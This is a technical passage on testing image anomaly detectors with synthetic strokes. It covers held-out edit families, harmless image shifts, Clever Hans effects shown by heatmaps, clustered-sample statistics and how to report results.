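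With five families, the developer can train and tune the detector on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each family has been the test set once. Suppose a detector's AUROC on strokes is 0.98 when its training includes strokes and 0.78 when it doesn't. The 0.20 difference comes from training on the type of mark used in the test. The lower figure is a better guide to how the detector will do on anomalies that nobody anticipated.

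It is harder to check whether a pretrained network has already seen edits like those in the test set, because its training may have included colour jitter, blurring or blanked-out patches. If the developer can't find out which alterations the training included, the report should say so and not describe the test edits as unseen.

### A few natural anomalies

Even a few natural anomalies can reveal a large bias. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on strokes and 0.80 on 20 photographs of real scratches. With many inliers, the second figure has a standard error of about 0.06, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92. This interval is too wide to estimate performance in use precisely, but it lies below 0.95, which is good evidence that real scratches are harder to detect than the strokes.

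The developer should not use these 20 photographs to choose between versions of the detector. The tester can also look at each photograph that the detector misses to see how to improve the strokes. If most of the missed scratches are pale and all the strokes are dark, the tester can add pale strokes.

Emmott and colleagues require benchmark anomalies to come from a real process that differs from the one behind the normal data. Strokes do not meet this requirement. A factory that has no photographs of real faults can come closer by damaging a few spare parts by hand, as the MVTec AD team did, and photographing them with its usual camera and lighting.

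### Changes that a detector should ignore

A detector that reacts to every change would do well on most of the checks so far, because they all reward reacting to change. A test therefore also needs inliers that have been changed in harmless ways and are still inliers. For a scratch detector, these changes might include dimmer lighting, a slightly different camera position or a loose fibre.

Efe and Temizel measured the effect of such changes in an October 2026 study, *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*. They tested detectors on real photographs of correct products and of products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They randomly left each photograph unchanged, darkened it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank it by 5%, 10% or 15% and extended its edges to fill the frame. They avoided brightening, which can turn pale areas pure white and erase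 parts, and zooming in, which can cut parts off, because either edit could have accidentally created a real anomaly.

The table gives AUROCs for four detectors that compare each image with normal ones. The middle column gives the average AUROC when all the images in a test have the same alteration, and the last column gives the AUROC for the random mixture.

| Detector | Unaltered images | Same alteration throughout | Random mixture |
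|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.750 | 0.681 |
| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.856 | 0.623 |
| LogSAD | 0.892 | 0.775 | 0.739 |
| PatchCore | 0.754 | 0.683 | 0.657 |

On the random mixture, AUROC fell by amounts ranging from 9.7 points for PatchCore to 34.1 for SALAD, where one point is 0.01. The two detectors that did best on unaltered images lost the most, and LogSAD moved from third place to first.

The middle column helps explain why. Most of SALAD's loss appears only when the conditions are mixed. It still separates faulty products from correct ones fairly well when all the photographs are dark, but darkening changes all the scores, so one threshold no longer suits every image. A factory could fix much of this by controlling the lighting or setting a threshold for each condition. Most of CSAD's loss appears even when every image has the same alteration, and a new threshold can't restore that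 part.

Efe and Temizel also built a classifier that doesn't compare images with normal ones. To avoid an unfair advantage, they trained one version without changes in brightness or zoom. Its AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.925. However, all the changes in the study were simulated, and real dim light also adds noise and uneven shadows, so losses on a production line could be larger or smaller.

In a stroke test, the tester can set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inliers and then measure the share of harmlessly altered inliers that the detector flags, which should stay near 5%. The tester can also compute the AUROC between stroke outliers and harmlessly altered inliers. If a detector separates strokes from untouched images with an AUROC of 0.95 but strokes from dimmed images with only 0.55, it reacts about as strongly to dimming as to strokes.

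### Right answers for the wrong reason

The Clever Hans effect occurs when a system gives right answers for the wrong reasons. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* traces the name to a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression.

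Anomaly detectors can fail in the same way. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a popular image collection, have a watermark in the lower left corner. Liznerski and colleagues trained a detector to treat horses as anomalies and other photographs as normal, then made heatmaps of the anomaly scores across each image. In some images the watermark scored high and the horse low. These would count as correct detections in an AUROC, although the detector might miss the same horse without a watermark.

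A stroke test is well suited to checking for this, because the program has saved a mask of every stroke. The tester can compare the mask with a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the score. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, did this with cosine similarity. If h is the list of heatmap values, with negative values set to zero, and m is the list of mask values, then

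cosine similarity = Σ hᵢmᵢ / (√Σ hᵢ² × √Σ mᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the heatmap matches the mask exactly, apart from its overall scale, and 0 if the two don't overlap. They define a Clever Hans score as the AUROC minus this similarity. The next table gives some of their results on MNIST-C, with the similarities worked out by subtraction. Kernel density estimation scores an image by its pixel distance from the training images.

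| Detector | Corruption | AUROC | Cosine similarity | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Dotted line | 0.685 | 0.366 | 0.319 |
| Kernel density estimation | Zigzag | 0.840 | 0.526 | 0.314 |
| Deep one-class | Dotted line | 0.864 | 0.380 | 0.484 |
| Deep one-class | Stripe | 1.000 | 0.403 | 0.597 |

On dotted lines, kernel density estimation highlighted both the line and the whole area of the digit. On stripes, the deep one-class detector found every outlier by reacting only to the edges of the stripes. That would be a problem if the real anomalies had soft edges.

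The Clever Hans score is hard to interpret by itself. The two detectors had nearly the same similarity on dotted lines, but the second had a much higher Clever Hans score because its AUROC was higher. A detector that fails completely and has a meaningless heatmap could get a low score. Reporting the AUROC and the similarity separately avoids this ambiguity.

Cosine similarity also depends on the size of the mark, so similarities for small and large marks are not directly comparable. A heatmap that is equally bright everywhere doesn't locate the stroke, but its similarity to a mask covering a fraction a of the image is √a. That is √(60/784), or about 0.28, for the 60-pixel stroke on an MNIST digit, and 0.1 for a stroke covering 1% of the image.

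A second measure is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the mask. If half of the total is spread evenly over the 60-pixel stroke and half evenly over the rest of the digit image, the cosine similarity is 0.96, close to its maximum of 1 despite all the score outside the stroke. The share inside the mask is 0.5, compared with 0.077 for a uniform heatmap.

Neither measure works when a colour change covers the whole image, because the mask then includes every pixel and a uniform heatmap gets a perfect result. The greyscale test described earlier is more useful in that case.

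### A detector that reacted to wood grain

Heatmaps have also shown detectors flagging physical defects for the wrong reasons. Kernel density estimation, the detector mentioned earlier that reacted to wood grain, had the highest AUROC (0.947) of the nine that Ruff and colleagues compared on MVTec AD's wood photographs. This was surprising for a method that only compares pixels. The heatmaps showed the reaction to grain on the stained board and on others. Ruff and colleagues concluded that the grain happened to be related to the defects in this test set.

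They then made the detector blur each image horizontally, which weakened the grain but kept the defects. The AUROC fell to 0.87, which they consider a more realistic estimate of how the detector would do on other wood. But the average cosine similarity rose only from 0.34 to 0.38, so much of the score still seems to come from the wrong places. They did not test the new version on a fresh set of boards, which would be the best way to check their estimate.

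In a stroke test, the tester can prevent this problem by including an unaltered copy of every source image among the inliers. The grain is then the same in both groups and can't help to separate them. The problem returns if the tester draws strokes on one batch of boards and uses another batch as inliers.

A heatmap is more convincing when it leads to a prediction that someone tests. In the 2024 resizing experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues used heatmaps to find that fine detail in the background was adding to the simple detector's scores. This suggested that a smoother resizing method would worsen the detector's performance, and it did. Adding a slight blur before the detector almost removed the effect. With the blur, the F1 score was 0.94 for the original resizing and 0.93 for the smoother one.

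Heatmaps have limits. Ruff and colleagues used a method that starts by rewriting the detector as an equivalent neural network, and they note that different rewritings can give different heatmaps. A heatmap also explains the whole score, including the parts that were there before the edit, so the tester can subtract the source image's heatmap from the outlier's to see what the stroke added. To test the stroke directly, the tester can restore the original pixels under it and leave the rest of the edited file unchanged. If the score stays high, the stroke was not the reason for it. The tester should look at a random sample of heatmaps, because a few hand-picked ones can support almost any explanation.

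### How much information 1,000 outliers carry

A program can produce 1,000 outliers by drawing 20 different strokes on each of 50 photographs. These carry much less information than 1,000 outliers from different photographs, because strokes on the same photograph tend to get similar results. For example, if the photograph shows a very plain object, a stroke may be easy to find anywhere on it.

Medical and educational researchers have the same problem when they study patients from the same clinic or students from the same class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

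design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items in each group, and ρ is the within-group correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry about as much information.

For a fixed set of inliers, the AUROC is the average, over all outliers, of the share of inliers that score lower than the outlier, with ties counted as half. The design effect formula therefore applies to these shares. If the shares for strokes on the same source image have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect for 20 strokes per image is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and 1,000 outliers have an effective sample size of 1,000/10.5, or about 95.

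| Source images | Strokes per image | Outliers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Drawing ten times as many strokes on the same 50 photographs barely increases the effective sample size, while using twice as many photographs nearly doubles it. Even a correlation of 0.01 within groups of 100 items makes the standard error about 1.41 times as large, according to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that if all the members of a group are identical, measuring more than one has no benefit.

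Suppose the AUROC is 0.90 and the shares have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the 1,000 outliers are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 0.89 to 0.91. With an effective sample size of 95, it is about 0.86 to 0.94. Another detector with an AUROC of 0.88 would look clearly worse by the first calculation but not by the second.

The tester doesn't need to know ρ to get a suitable interval. Resampling by source image takes the correlation into account automatically. The program

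1. picks 50 source images at random from the original 50, allowing repeats,
2. includes all 20 outliers from each picked image, and its unaltered version if that is among the inliers,
3. resamples any other inliers in the same way and computes the AUROC,
4. repeats this 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two detectors, the program should score both on the same resampled images and record the difference in AUROC each time. This is more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because a photograph that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. The interval covers only chance variation in which photographs were tested, not the choice of strokes, so a narrow interval for strokes doesn't show that the AUROC on real scratches is similar.

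### What to report

The choice of measure can also make a result misleading. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, showed that F1 and average precision rise when a test contains a larger share of anomalies, even if the detector stays the same. For example, a detector that catches 80% of outliers and wrongly flags 5% of inliers has an F1 score of 0.70 on a test with 100 inliers and 10 outliers, but 0.86 if the test has 100 of each.

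F1 and average precision depend on the share of outliers in the test set. This matters especially for artificial outliers, because a program can make as many as the tester wants. Fourure and colleagues recommend AUROC instead. A tester who still reports F1 or average precision should also give the share of outliers.

Results for different kinds of anomaly should also stay separate, as Röchner and colleagues argue. A report on a stroke or colour-change test should include

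- the real event that the edit stands for, and whether the detector should flag it,
- the edit's formula, settings and seed, the finished images, and how many images the program discarded,
- the number of source images, outliers per source image and inliers,
- the alterations used in training and tuning, and the families of edits held out,
- AUROC and FPR95 for each family and severity, with intervals resampled by source image,
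- the results for sham edits, trivial detectors and harmless changes,
- the results on natural anomalies, with their number.

For an invented test of a detector for steel lids, a summary that claims no more than the results show might read:

"We tested the detector on 1,000 images of steel lids with dark strokes 1 to 3 pixels wide, made from 50 photographs. We used no strokes in training or tuning. The detector had an AUROC of 0.90 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.94), compared with 0.62 for an edge count. On 20 lids with real scratches, its AUROC was 0.80 (0.68 to 0.92). We did not test dents or stains."
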